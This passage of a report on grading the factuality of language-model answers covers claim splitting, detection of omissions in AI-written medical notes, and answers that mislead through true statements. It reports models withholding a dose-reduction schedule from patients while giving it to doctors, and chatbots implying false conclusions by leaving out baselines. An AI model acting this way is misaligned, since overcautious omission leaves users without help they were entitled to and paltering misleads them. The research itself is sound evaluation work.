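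*MiniCheck* (2024) compared checking whole statements with checking their claims separately, using about 13,000 statements, nearly all written by language models, from ten datasets. A split statement passed only if the checker accepted every claim in it. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3 to 75.6 percent and its cost from $107 to $212. For seven smaller checkers, the effect on balanced accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. The paper adds that splitting may still be useful for finding evidence, since the benchmark already supplied documents to check each statement against.

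Huang trained a better splitter to produce claims that cover the whole text, stay faithful to it and don't overlap. In tests it scored 94 percent for completeness and 99 percent for correctness. But when Huang used it with the same seven small checkers on the same benchmark, all seven still scored lower than they had on whole statements, by 0.1 to 6.6 points. The best checker fell from 74.7 to 72.4 percent.

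Huang suggests that the rule for combining the results causes the problem, because a true statement fails if the checker wrongly rejects any of its claims. All-or-nothing scoring of long answers magnifies a grader's mistakes in the same way.

Hu and colleagues found that the effect of splitting depends on both the checker and the text. They used a gentler rule that averages the checker's claim scores, giving low scores more weight. The table shows balanced accuracy on single claims from Wikipedia and on longer ChatGPT answers.

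| Text | Checker | Whole text | VeriScore's splitter | WiCE's splitter | FActScore's splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On the Wikipedia claims, two of the three splitters slightly improved the weaker checker, AlignScore, while all three made MiniCheck worse. On the ChatGPT answers, VeriScore's splitter helped both checkers. FActScore's splitter cut the text most finely and hurt the stronger checker in each pair the most.

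Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let *A*(*k*) be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity *k*. If the whole text has complexity *k*ₒ and the chance of a search error is *e*, accuracy without splitting is:

*A*(*k*ₒ) × (1 − *e*)

Splitting lowers the complexity to *k*_d, which makes each judgement easier. But every claim needs its own search, and the splitting can go wrong too. If *E* is the combined error from both sources, accuracy with splitting is:

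*A*(*k*_d) × (1 − *E*)

Suppose *e* is 5 percent and *E* is 15 percent. A weak checker whose accuracy rises from 60 percent on whole texts to 80 percent on single claims would improve overall from 57 to 68 percent. A strong checker whose accuracy rises only from 90 to 94 percent would drop overall from 86 to 80 percent.

To test this, the researchers combined sentences from Bing Chat's answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences. They told GPT-4o to split each text into a fixed number of claims and measured the checker's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. For one-sentence texts, F1 fell from 0.94 with no splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. They therefore suggest producing no more claims than the text has sentences, far fewer than FActScore's average of more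 than four claims per sentence for ChatGPT.

The effect of splitting also depends on the evidence used to check each claim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improved accuracy only when the checker received evidence matched to each smaller claim. When the checker received the same evidence for every smaller claim, splitting did not help on two of the datasets and could make results worse.

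These studies test whether a checker reaches the right verdict on a whole text, so they are most relevant to response-level scores. A developer who wants to know which sentence is wrong still needs to split the answer, even if splitting makes the overall verdict slightly less reliable.

### Repairs and their costs

The Core filter from Jiang and colleagues removes padding from a list of claims. It starts with statements that would be true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists", and weights each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only those statements. "Marie Curie was a person" gets almost no weight, while a claim about her 1911 Nobel Prize gets a lot. Core then keeps the set of claims with the highest total weight, considering only sets in which no claim implies another. From the four claims about Michael Collins, it would keep the first, so the whole sentence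 would get no credit if the date were wrong.

In the padding experiment, Core put the normal Mistral biographies back in first place. It requires a list of trivial statements for each subject area and another model to judge which claims imply which. Core also lowers the scores of some normal answers. On medical questions, it reduced Mistral's score from 83.4 to 71.3 percent, so scores with and without the filter aren't comparable. Surprising claims aren't always the ones a user needs, which is a reason to weight claims by importance instead.

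VeriScore checks only verifiable claims and skips opinions and advice, so a model doesn't lose points for calling a café lovely. But its splitter also omits some important claims, such as the Su-57 answer's statement about what the aircraft's success depends on. Hu and colleagues found that VeriScore's splitter tended to omit context, while FActScore's more often split the text too finely. A model could therefore make a misleading prediction that isn't counted in its VeriScore.

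**Restoring context.** Many graders rewrite claims so that each makes sense alone. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) point out in *DnDScore* that this works against splitting, which is supposed to isolate one fact at a time. Suppose the Curie biography continues, "She moved to Paris in 1891." A grader might rewrite this as "Marie Curie, who was born in Kraków, moved to Paris in 1891." The move is true but the birthplace is false, and it is unclear which the checker should judge. If the checker rejects the claim, a true sentence is marked false because of an error copied from earlier in the biography.

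The researchers found that the methods used to split an answer into claims, restore their context and check them affected the final score. Their own method gives the checker each small claim together with its context, so the checker can use the context to understand the claim without having to verify all of that context.

Rewriting claims to stand alone can also add things the answer didn't say. In *TriQua*, VeriScore's claims were the most likely to make sense alone but less likely to follow from the original text. On the *MiniCheck* benchmark, restoring context raised GPT-4's cost from $107 to $161 without improving its accuracy. The researchers still expect restoring context to help when a grader has to search for evidence, because a search for "she moved there in 1891" would find little.

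Wanner and colleagues recommend comparing each claim with its original sentence and discarding any that don't follow from it. With FActScore's prompt, this removed about 2 percent of the claims from ChatGPT's biographies but raised ChatGPT's score from 52.2 to 59.9 percent. This is likely because the dataset includes refusals, such as apologies for having no information about a person. A splitter can still extract a claim or two from an apology, and discarding those claims removes the apology's near-zero score from the average.

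This check catches invented claims but not repeated ones, because repeated claims still follow from the text. Wanner and colleagues also rate splitters by how many claims per biography pass the check, and their Russell-inspired prompt does best, with 42.3. Huang objects that a splitter could do very well on this measure by repeatedly paraphrasing the same claims.

Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to check the claims for omissions, unclear references, excessive splitting and changes of meaning, then used its comments to revise them. On the ChatGPT answers, this raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy with FActScore's splitter from 57.9 to 67.0 percent, slightly above the 65.3 percent it achieved on whole texts. With VeriScore's splitter, which had caused fewer problems, accuracy rose only from 67.3 to 68.3 percent. The gap between the two splitters therefore shrank from 9.4 points to 1.3.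 The method requires at least one more call to a large model for every text.

Smaller claims aren't always easier to check. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on claims containing different numbers of facts. With Wikipedia evidence, one version of the Llama model was most confident about claims with one fact, another was most confident about claims with two, and a small model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims with four.

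The researchers then trained a program to decide whether to cut each claim in two, rewarding it when the checker became more confident. They used confidence as the reward because nobody had labelled the new claims as true or false. The table compares the program with FActScore's splitter when both are paired with a Llama checker that has retrieved evidence.

| Source and size of claims | Accuracy with FActScore's splitter | Accuracy with the trained program |
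|---|---|---|
| Perplexity AI, two facts | 49.3% | 75.3% |
| Perplexity AI, four facts | 48.3% | 66.4% |
| ChatGPT, two facts | 73.9% | 75.8% |
| ChatGPT, four facts | 84.4% | 65.2% |

The checker became more confident in all four cases, but its accuracy on ChatGPT's four-fact claims fell by 19 points. Several other combinations of splitter and checker scored exactly 83.5 percent on those claims, probably because they rejected every one, so the trained program may have done worse than simply rejecting everything. Lu and colleagues think the checker was too weak for ChatGPT's claims, which were more complex and lacked the citations that Perplexity AI provides.

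Fitting the splitter to the checker also makes scores harder to compare over time. An evaluator who upgrades the checker would have to retrain the splitter, and the new splitter would cut the same answers into different claims.

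## Why claim checks miss omissions

A grader checks only the claims an answer makes, however it splits the answer. Suppose a user asks what to bring to a visa appointment, and a chatbot correctly lists a passport, a photo and the fee but leaves out the appointment letter. The grader extracts three claims, finds evidence for each and scores the answer 100 percent. Finer splitting, a wider search or a better checker wouldn't change the score, because the answer doesn't mention the letter.

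Grading the whole response still misses omissions if the grader checks only for errors. The visa answer contains no errors, so it passes even though it leaves out a required document. Recall up to *K* also misses the omission because it only counts supported claims. To find it, the grader needs a list of required documents from a source other than the answer, such as the embassy's website.

A capable grader might flag the letter without a list, so some evaluators just ask it whether anything important is missing. Catching omissions matters most in fields such as medicine, where Wu and colleagues found that most errors in models' advice were omissions. Graders have done poorly in tests of this approach so far, even when they had all the information they needed.

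### Finding a gap with the original in hand

The easiest version of the task gives a model a complete document and a copy with parts removed, and asks what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,302 tests of this kind, made by removing about a tenth of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. In the poetry tests, the prompt presents the shortened poem as a recitation and asks which lines the speaker missed. The score is F1, which is high only if the model names most of the missing lines and few others.

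The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged 71.2 percent. To check that the omissions caused the difficulty, the researchers reversed the task for three models by inserting unrelated Harry Potter text. All three then scored about 99.5 percent on poems, compared with 30 to 74 percent when lines were missing.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer gives more or less attention to each piece of its input, and missing text leaves it nothing to attend to. When the researchers put a placeholder wherever a line was missing, scores rose by an average of 35.7 percent. This fits their explanation, but a placeholder also marks where text is missing, which would make the task easier whatever the cause. The best models scored about 96 percent on number sequences, so the limit isn't absolute.

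These results are from 2025 models. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which reran the benchmark, notes that one of the strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is no longer available. Newer models may do much better, but a grader's usual job is harder than this test because the grader has no complete version of the answer to compare with.

### Missing facts in doctors' notes

AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft the doctor's notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM graders notice when such a note leaves something out. They did the study at Composo, which builds AI evaluation tools. The grader reads the consultation transcript, so it has all the facts, but it can't compare the note with the transcript line by line because the note is a summary.

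The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with a complete note and a copy containing one planted error. They removed a fact, such as an allergy to an antibiotic, in 298 pairs and added or altered something in the other 202. They took the facts from the transcripts because the clinicians' own notes on the same consultations were not reliable enough. Their audit of 98 of those notes found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every one.

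The study then tested eight grader designs, which combined three choices: whether to check only accuracy or completeness as well, whether to ask for a yes or no answer or a score out of ten, and whether to ask once or eight times. The main measure was paired discrimination, the chance that a grader scores the flawed note below the complete version of the same note, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Across the eight designs, paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

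In ordinary use, a grader sees one note without a complete version to compare it with. The yes-or-no graders that also checked completeness flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32 percent of the complete notes. The graders that gave scores flagged fewer notes but were no better at telling the two kinds apart. The best of them flagged 8.3 percent of notes with omissions and 6.5 percent of complete ones.

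Changing the instructions helped only a little. The prompt for Composo's own grader included a line stating that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line lowered the grader's detection of omissions from 16.4 to 13.1 percent. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6 percent, while the share of complete notes flagged stayed at 12.1 percent. Giving one grader more room to reason raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but it also improved on added and altered content, so the gap between the two kinds of error did not close.

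The size of the problem depends on the model. When rerun with a Gemini model, two of the eight designs still did far better on added or altered content (0.95 and 0.96) than on omissions (0.55 and 0.68). But one of them detected about a fifth of the omissions while flagging fewer than 4 percent of complete notes, which none of the original eight could do.

People miss omissions too, though perhaps no more often than they miss other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the objective errors.

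### Checking against a list of facts

The remedy that worked best was to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The grader then has a specific question it can answer from the text, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?", rather than the open-ended "Is anything missing?"

Fox and colleagues tested two versions. One is a pipeline with separate steps:

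1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported or repeated facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A grader decides whether each fact is in the note.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The other version does the listing and checking in a single call. An automatic prompt optimizer wrote its instructions. This version works only if the model can reason at sufficient length.

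An ordinary grader's paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63 when it was given the pipeline's list of facts but still asked for one overall score. With a separate verdict on each fact, it was 0.79. By this comparison, having the list accounted for 0.06 of the 0.22 improvement, and answering a closed question about every item accounted for the rest.

Even good verdicts on individual facts don't help if the evaluator combines them badly. Fox and colleagues also tried a simple method modelled on RAGAS, a widely used evaluation library. It extracted about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover every one. It flagged 99.0 percent of the notes with omissions, but also 98.7 percent of the complete ones, because a good note leaves out some of what people say in a consultation.

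The individual fact checks contained information about omissions that the all-or-nothing flag discarded. The share of facts that a note covered gave a paired discrimination of 0.82 on omissions, better than any grader that judged the note as a whole. With a better cutoff on this coverage score, the recipe could detect 20.9 percent of notes with omissions while flagging 10 percent of complete ones.

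Averaging also loses information. The pipeline checks about 38 facts per note, so one missing fact lowers the average by less than three percentage points, even if that fact is a dangerous allergy. Complete notes averaged 95.3 percent coverage, and notes with a planted omission averaged 92.9 percent. Ordinary variation between complete notes can easily hide a difference that small.

Counting only critical facts avoids both problems. In one test using the same verdicts for both methods, this rule detected 20.6 percent of the notes with omissions and the averaged score detected 7.6 percent, each with a false-alarm rate of 2.1 percent. The table gives results on the full evaluation set, which has 293 notes with omissions and 112 complete ones.

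| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question on accuracy and completeness, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score for accuracy and completeness, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Simple recipe: flag if any fact is not fully covered | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Pipeline: flag if any critical fact is absent | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single call that lists the facts and checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

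The single call detects more omissions and costs about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. But the single call returns only a score, while the pipeline's output includes the missing fact, so a doctor knows what to add.

Both methods still miss most omissions, and they do worst when the fact also appears elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind and the single call flagged four. Whether these count as omissions is debatable, since the information is still there, but the remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, where a hurried reader might not look for it.

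A fact list also can't replace a claim checker, because an invented symptom doesn't reduce the share of real facts that a note covers. The pipeline's coverage score was worse at detecting added or altered content than any of the eight ordinary graders. The single call did well on both omissions and these errors.

The study's exact percentages are uncertain for several reasons. Fox and colleagues designed the pipeline they recommend, and the physician who checked samples of its output was one of them. They settled on the flagging rules for both methods after seeing some of the results, and no outside clinicians labelled the omissions. However, they published the benchmark, the graders' judgements on it and the prompts, so others can repeat the tests.

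The settings also did not carry over to real notes. In a set of 261 notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 22.4 percent of those in which an earlier review had found no error, and the single call flagged 44.2 percent. Some of these flags may have been correct, since the earlier review was strict about what it counted as an error. After the researchers reset its cutoff, the single call flagged 32.2 percent of notes with a known omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2 percent.

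Listing facts first may not help a model that is writing a note rather than checking one. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked notes that a language model wrote under 18 setups, with 25 consultations in each. When the model extracted facts from the transcript before writing, its notes had 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations, compared with 24 and 4 in an earlier setup that used a structured prompt.

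### Separate scores for false and missing advice

A doctor's note can be checked against a transcript, but medical advice has no such source, so someone has to write down what a good answer needs. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) lists these requirements for 60 medical scenarios, in most of which a model's caution conflicts with the user's need for help. In one, a patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam (Xanax) for three years and has ten days of pills left. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, a new one can't see them for six weeks, and their family doctor won't prescribe the drug. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks for a schedule for reducing the dose.

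Gringras, a physician, listed six to eight critical actions for each scenario. Six models answered every scenario ten times, giving 3,600 responses. Claude Opus 4.6 then graded a smaller set of 785 responses against the lists. It scored commission harm from 0 to 3 and omission harm from 0 to 4, where lower scores are better.

| Model | Commission harm | Omission harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 1.13 |
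| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 2.28 |
| Mistral Large | 0.61 | 0.86 |

Llama 4 and Mistral Large have almost identical commission scores, but Llama 4's omission score is more than twice Mistral Large's. An evaluator who counted only wrong statements would see almost no difference between them. The omission scores of Opus, DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemini are too close to rank.

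GPT-5.2 ranks first for commission and fifth for omission, but this contrast is less secure because 18 of its 125 graded responses were empty, and each got the maximum omission score of 4. Without them, its average omission score is 0.64, the lowest of the six models. Nearly all of its empty responses in the full set had used up the limit of 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) that Gringras set, so the test settings may have caused them. An empty response is no use to a patient, but it would count as harmless in a test for commission errors because it makes no false claims.

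Gringras also tested whether models' omissions came from a lack of knowledge. The benchmark has 22 pairs of scenarios in which a patient and a doctor ask about much the same case. When a psychiatrist asked about the alprazolam case, Opus gave a schedule in all five graded responses. When the patient asked, it gave none, although it warned about stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a prescription. Across five models, excluding GPT-5.2, omission harm was 0.38 points higher on average for patients. With Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, the average gap was 0.22 points and came mostly from Llama 4, while Opus's gap nearly disappeared.

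The two graders' scores differed mainly because their criteria differed. Opus checked each critical action, while Gemini used a rubric that assigned zero omission harm to a response offering a viable way forward and capped the score at 1 if the response gave at least one concrete step the user could take. Telling the alprazolam patient to go to an emergency department could meet both conditions. Gemini gave a zero to 477 of the 551 responses that Opus scored at least 1 for omission.

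Two physicians who used Gemini's rubric agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. A better grader probably wouldn't have solved the problem, because the rubric allowed the omission. The choice of grader still affected the scores. When several models applied the same rubrics, Google's gave the lowest omission scores and Anthropic's the highest.

The results have other limits. Apart from six controls in which caution was the right answer, Gringras kept only scenarios that had triggered caution in at least four models in pilot tests. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Opus graded its own responses as well as other models'. Of the 785 scores, 540 came from a pilot run, although Gringras's registered plan excluded pilot data from the main analysis.

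The scores also rest on the assumption that giving information is better than withholding it when the user can't get ordinary care. A reader who worries more about patients reducing a dangerous drug unsupervised might consider some of these omissions good judgement. Even the reference answer for the alprazolam case calls a ten-day schedule only an incomplete emergency measure.

### How strict the reviewer is

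Evaluators must also decide how important a missing fact has to be before it counts, and this can change the result more than the choice of model does. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes on 142 consultations, giving 565 notes. Language models searched the notes for errors and proposed 5,898 that seemed important enough to review. Two other graders tried to reject each one, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 remaining findings were in 177 notes, or 31.3 percent of the total.

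The researchers told the graders to reject a proposed error whenever they could defend rejecting it. To measure the effect of that instruction, they had the stricter grader review the proposed errors for 115 of the notes again, using the same evidence but keeping anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of proposed errors it accepted rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. The share of sampled notes with a verified failure rose from 28 percent under the original procedure to 97 percent under the lenient instruction.

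Two clinicians thought the strict procedure rejected real errors. A physician on the research team judged 20 of 21 accepted findings genuine, as well as all nine rejected findings in their sample. An independent clinician judged all the findings they reviewed genuine, including 12 accepted and four rejected. The researchers drew the rejected findings from those the graders had rated important, so these reviews don't show how many of the other rejections were mistakes.

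Strict grading affects omissions more than fabrications. Omissions made up 23.1 percent of the verified errors in this audit, compared with 54 to 86 percent in three others that Fox and colleagues reviewed. The lower share doesn't mean the three scribes left out less, because the graders accepted 24.6 percent of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1 percent of the proposed omissions. A grader can check whether a drug appears in the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing remark belonged in the note, and a strict grader will usually reject the proposed omission.

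The graders also didn't count a fact as missing if it appeared anywhere in the note. This explained 10 of the 40 rejected omissions that the researchers sampled. An auditor who expected to find an allergy under "Allergies" would have counted some of these as errors.

Results can be closer when studies count the same thing. In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues (2026), physicians reported accidental omissions in 18 percent of their AI-drafted notes. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified omission in 15.4 percent of the notes in their study. Both figures are shares of notes, so they can be compared, but the studies used very different reviewers and the agreement may be partly luck.

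### Errors per sentence and errors per note

The choice of denominator can make omissions look rarer than they are. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, doctors compared 450 AI-written notes with their transcripts. The researchers divided the number of hallucinations by the number of sentences in the notes, where hallucinations appear, but divided the number of omissions by the number of sentences in the transcripts, which contain the information the notes left out.

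| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate per sentence | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Per note, there were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations. The per-sentence omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate because omissions are divided by the number of sentences in the transcript (110 on average) and hallucinations by the number in the note (29 on average). Many of the omissions were minor. Among errors that could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, omissions were 3.4 times as common as hallucinations.

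The denominator of the 3.45 percent rate also includes every sentence in the conversation, even any greetings and small talk that nobody would expect in a note. The doctors counted a missing sentence as an omission only if it was clinically relevant. If a quarter of the sentences were relevant, the notes would have left out 13.8 percent of the relevant ones.

The totals show only that at most 19 percent of notes had a major hallucination and at most 64 percent had a major omission. A buyer therefore can't compare Asgari and colleagues' 1.47 percent with the 31.3 percent in the audit of commercial scribes, even though both describe errors in AI-written medical notes. It also matters that Asgari and colleagues list their affiliation as Tortus AI, a scribe vendor.

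### Who decides what was required

Defenders of claim-level scoring reply that every useful answer leaves things out. A user who asks for a quick summary doesn't want every relevant fact, and a score that penalizes every omission would push developers towards longer answers, as unadjusted rubric scores already can. Fox and colleagues found evidence for part of this. When they extended the pipeline's rule from critical facts to supporting ones, it flagged 59.0 percent of notes with omissions but also 35.7 percent of complete notes.

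Evaluators usually account for omissions by weighting missing facts by importance, as *Beyond Precision* (2026) does in its measure of recall. But it is harder to agree on whether a fact is important than on whether it is true. When two models graded the same clinical details without a rubric, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate comparison with a written rubric, agreement between two graders was 0.66.

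Clinicians can also disagree with a grader about what is critical. Without seeing the pipeline's grades, the physician on the team regraded ten facts it had called critical and agreed on only one. After seeing more context, the physician agreed on six. The physician still thought all ten were clinically material, so the disagreement was about how serious each omission was, and the flagging rule depends on that judgment.

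Some questions don't have a fixed list of required facts. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* gives the example of explaining how an everyday object reached its modern form. An account can include every milestone and still be wrong because it puts them in the wrong order. That account would get full marks on a checklist that scores each milestone separately. The paper proposes rubrics that also record order, grouping and how many examples are enough.

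The best source for a list of what an answer should include depends on the task. For the visa applicant, the embassy can supply the list, and because it also decides whom to turn away, a missing document is almost as easy to verify as a false claim. A consultation transcript shows what the doctor and patient said, but not which parts the next doctor will need. For the alprazolam patient, Gringras used published guidelines, but none covered the exact ten-day schedule in the reference answer, so part of the standard was one physician's judgement.

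Reporting omissions separately from false statements makes such judgements easier to challenge. A reader who thinks Gringras expected too much of the models can then set aside the omission scores and still use the commission scores. With a single combined score, that reader couldn't tell whether a poor result came from dangerous advice or from a refusal they agreed with.

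## How true statements can add up to a misleading answer

Leaving out a fact can do more than leave a reader uninformed. It can also make the true statements around the gap suggest something false. Suppose a user with a sore knee asks whether a course of laser treatment is worth paying for, and a chatbot replies with three sentences:

- In a trial, 70 percent of people who had the laser treatment felt better within six weeks.
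- None of them had a serious side effect.
- More than 40 clinics now offer the treatment.

In this invented case, all three sentences are true. But the trial also had a comparison group, who lay under the same machine with the laser switched off, and 71 percent of them felt better too. Suppose larger trials found the same, so the treatment doesn't work. The user will probably still conclude that it works, and pay for it.

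| Claim | Stated or implied | Label |
|---|---|---|
| In a trial, 70 percent of treated people felt better within six weeks | stated | supported |
| None of them had a serious side effect | stated | supported |
| More than 40 clinics offer the treatment | stated | supported |
| The treatment makes a sore knee more likely to improve | implied | **refuted** |

A grader that extracts only what the answer states will check the first three claims and score the answer 100 percent. To catch the problem, the grader would have to add the unstated fourth claim, and even that would lower the score only to 75 percent.

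Omitting a baseline is one of several ways an answer can mislead with true statements. The table gives other examples for the same treatment.

| How the answer misleads | What it says | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Selective evidence | One trial found that the treatment reduced pain. | Five larger trials found no effect. |
| Missing baseline | 70 percent of treated people felt better. | So did 71 percent of the comparison group. |
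| Implied causation | A clinic opened in the town, and sales of painkillers fell. | Sales fell everywhere that year. |
| Misplaced emphasis | Five sentences describe how comfortable the treatment is, and a sixth says that it doesn't work. | Nothing, but a hurried reader may miss the sixth sentence. |
| Lost uncertainty | Researchers found that patients recovered in half the time. | The study had 12 patients, and the researchers called the result preliminary. |
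| Merged identities | Dr Silva invented the treatment. Dr Silva won a national prize for surgery. | They are two different doctors. |

### Implicature and paltering

The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term implicature for what a speaker conveys without stating it. He argued that listeners expect speakers to be cooperative, which includes being relevant and informative enough. If a guest asks whether there is any cake left and the host replies, "There are some biscuits," the guest will conclude that the cake is gone. Similarly, someone who asks whether a treatment is worth the money will assume that the 70 percent figure is relevant to the question. A speaker can cancel an implicature by saying more, and the chatbot could have done so with one sentence about the comparison group.

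*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies people who mislead in this way on purpose. It defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression. Suppose a company's sales have grown for ten years, but its manager expects them to be flat next year. If a buyer asks about next year and the manager replies that sales have grown consistently for a decade, the manager is paltering. Staying silent while the buyer assumes growth will continue would be a lie by omission.

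In one experiment, 80 students each tried to sell an imaginary property to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing, so the researchers prompted the sellers to ask what the buyer planned. Every buyer planned commercial development. Some told the truth, some lied, and others paltered, which means they misled the seller with true statements, such as that they had only ever developed residential property before.

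| Buyer's reply | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price sellers would accept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The differences between paltering and lying were not statistically significant, but with about 27 sellers per group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Sellers trusted the three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the truth, so they seem not to have suspected anything.

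People who discover a palter judge it harshly. In an online study of 155 people, Rogers and colleagues described a similar negotiation and then revealed what the buyer had known. On a scale from 1 to 7 (most unethical), participants rated the palter 4.3, the lie 4.6 and the honest reply 3.2. The difference between the palter and the lie was again not significant. In another study, participants judged a palter more harshly when it answered a direct question, as chatbot responses nearly always do, than when the speaker volunteered it.

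Paltering requires intent to mislead, and the buyers in the negotiation were coached in how to do it. We can score factuality without establishing what a model intended, if anything, because the reader ends up with the same false belief either way. But we can't use an experiment with coached buyers to estimate how often chatbots mislead people by accident.

### Two people in one biography

An early example with language models involves people who share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley by Llama-2-13b-chat, which says that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two Dick Hanleys, a swimmer born in 1936 and a man known for American football who died in 1970. The biography's FActScore is 100 percent because Wikipedia supports each fact about one Hanley or the other, even though the biography wrongly combines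 them into one person.

Chiang and Lee revised the metric to catch such cases. Their version, D-FActScore, works as follows:

1. A language model splits the biography into atomic facts, as in FActScore.
2. It groups together the facts that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. For each group, the grader finds the person whose Wikipedia page supports the most facts.
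4. It checks every fact in the group against that page alone.

Suppose a biography contains ten true facts, six about a swimmer named Hanley and four about another man named Hanley. If it reads as the life of one man, the facts form a single group and the score is 60 percent, because only six of them are about the same man. If the biography makes clear that there were two men, the same facts form two groups and the score is 100 percent.

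To test the metric, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. They gave each model five Wikipedia passages per name and told it to write a biography using only those passages. Three fact-checkers then scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would perceive | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
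| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which kept each fact accurate, while Tulu was better at distinguishing between the people. These are old models, and the researchers chose names that are easy to confuse, so the differences in scores don't show how common the problem is in ordinary biographies.

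The revised metric deals only with mixed-up identities. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, so a grader that checks them separately will miss the absurd link between them. A splitter could keep "because" and make the link a separate claim. This wouldn't help with the clinic and the painkiller sales, where the answer only mentions two events one after the other.

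### Missing background in news previews

*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) examines news previews, the headline and picture that people see on social media before they open an article. One headline says that members of the Turkish military are standing guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square. With the photo, it suggests that the soldiers are keeping order. According to the article, they were there as part of a failed coup.

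The researchers call a preview misleading if reading the article would substantially change someone's view of the event, such as what happened, what caused it, who was responsible or how serious it was. If the article only adds detail, the preview is not misleading. To apply this definition to thousands of previews, they used GPT-4.1 in three steps:

1. The model sees only the preview and describes what a reader would understand from it.
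2. It reads the full article and describes what a reader would understand from that.
3. It compares the two descriptions and decides whether the preview misleads.

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the same previews independently. The two models agreed on more than 84 percent of them, and the researchers discarded the rest. The final set has 6,000 previews, half of them misleading.

They then tested how well other models could detect the misleading previews when also given the article. All the models in the table have openly available weights, and "Thinking" marks versions that reason at length before answering. OMGuard is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that the researchers trained to compare what the preview suggests with what the article supports.

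| Model | Misleading previews flagged | Other previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 71% | 32% |
| Llama3-VL-90B | 58% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 76% | 19% |
| OMGuard | 88% | 16% |

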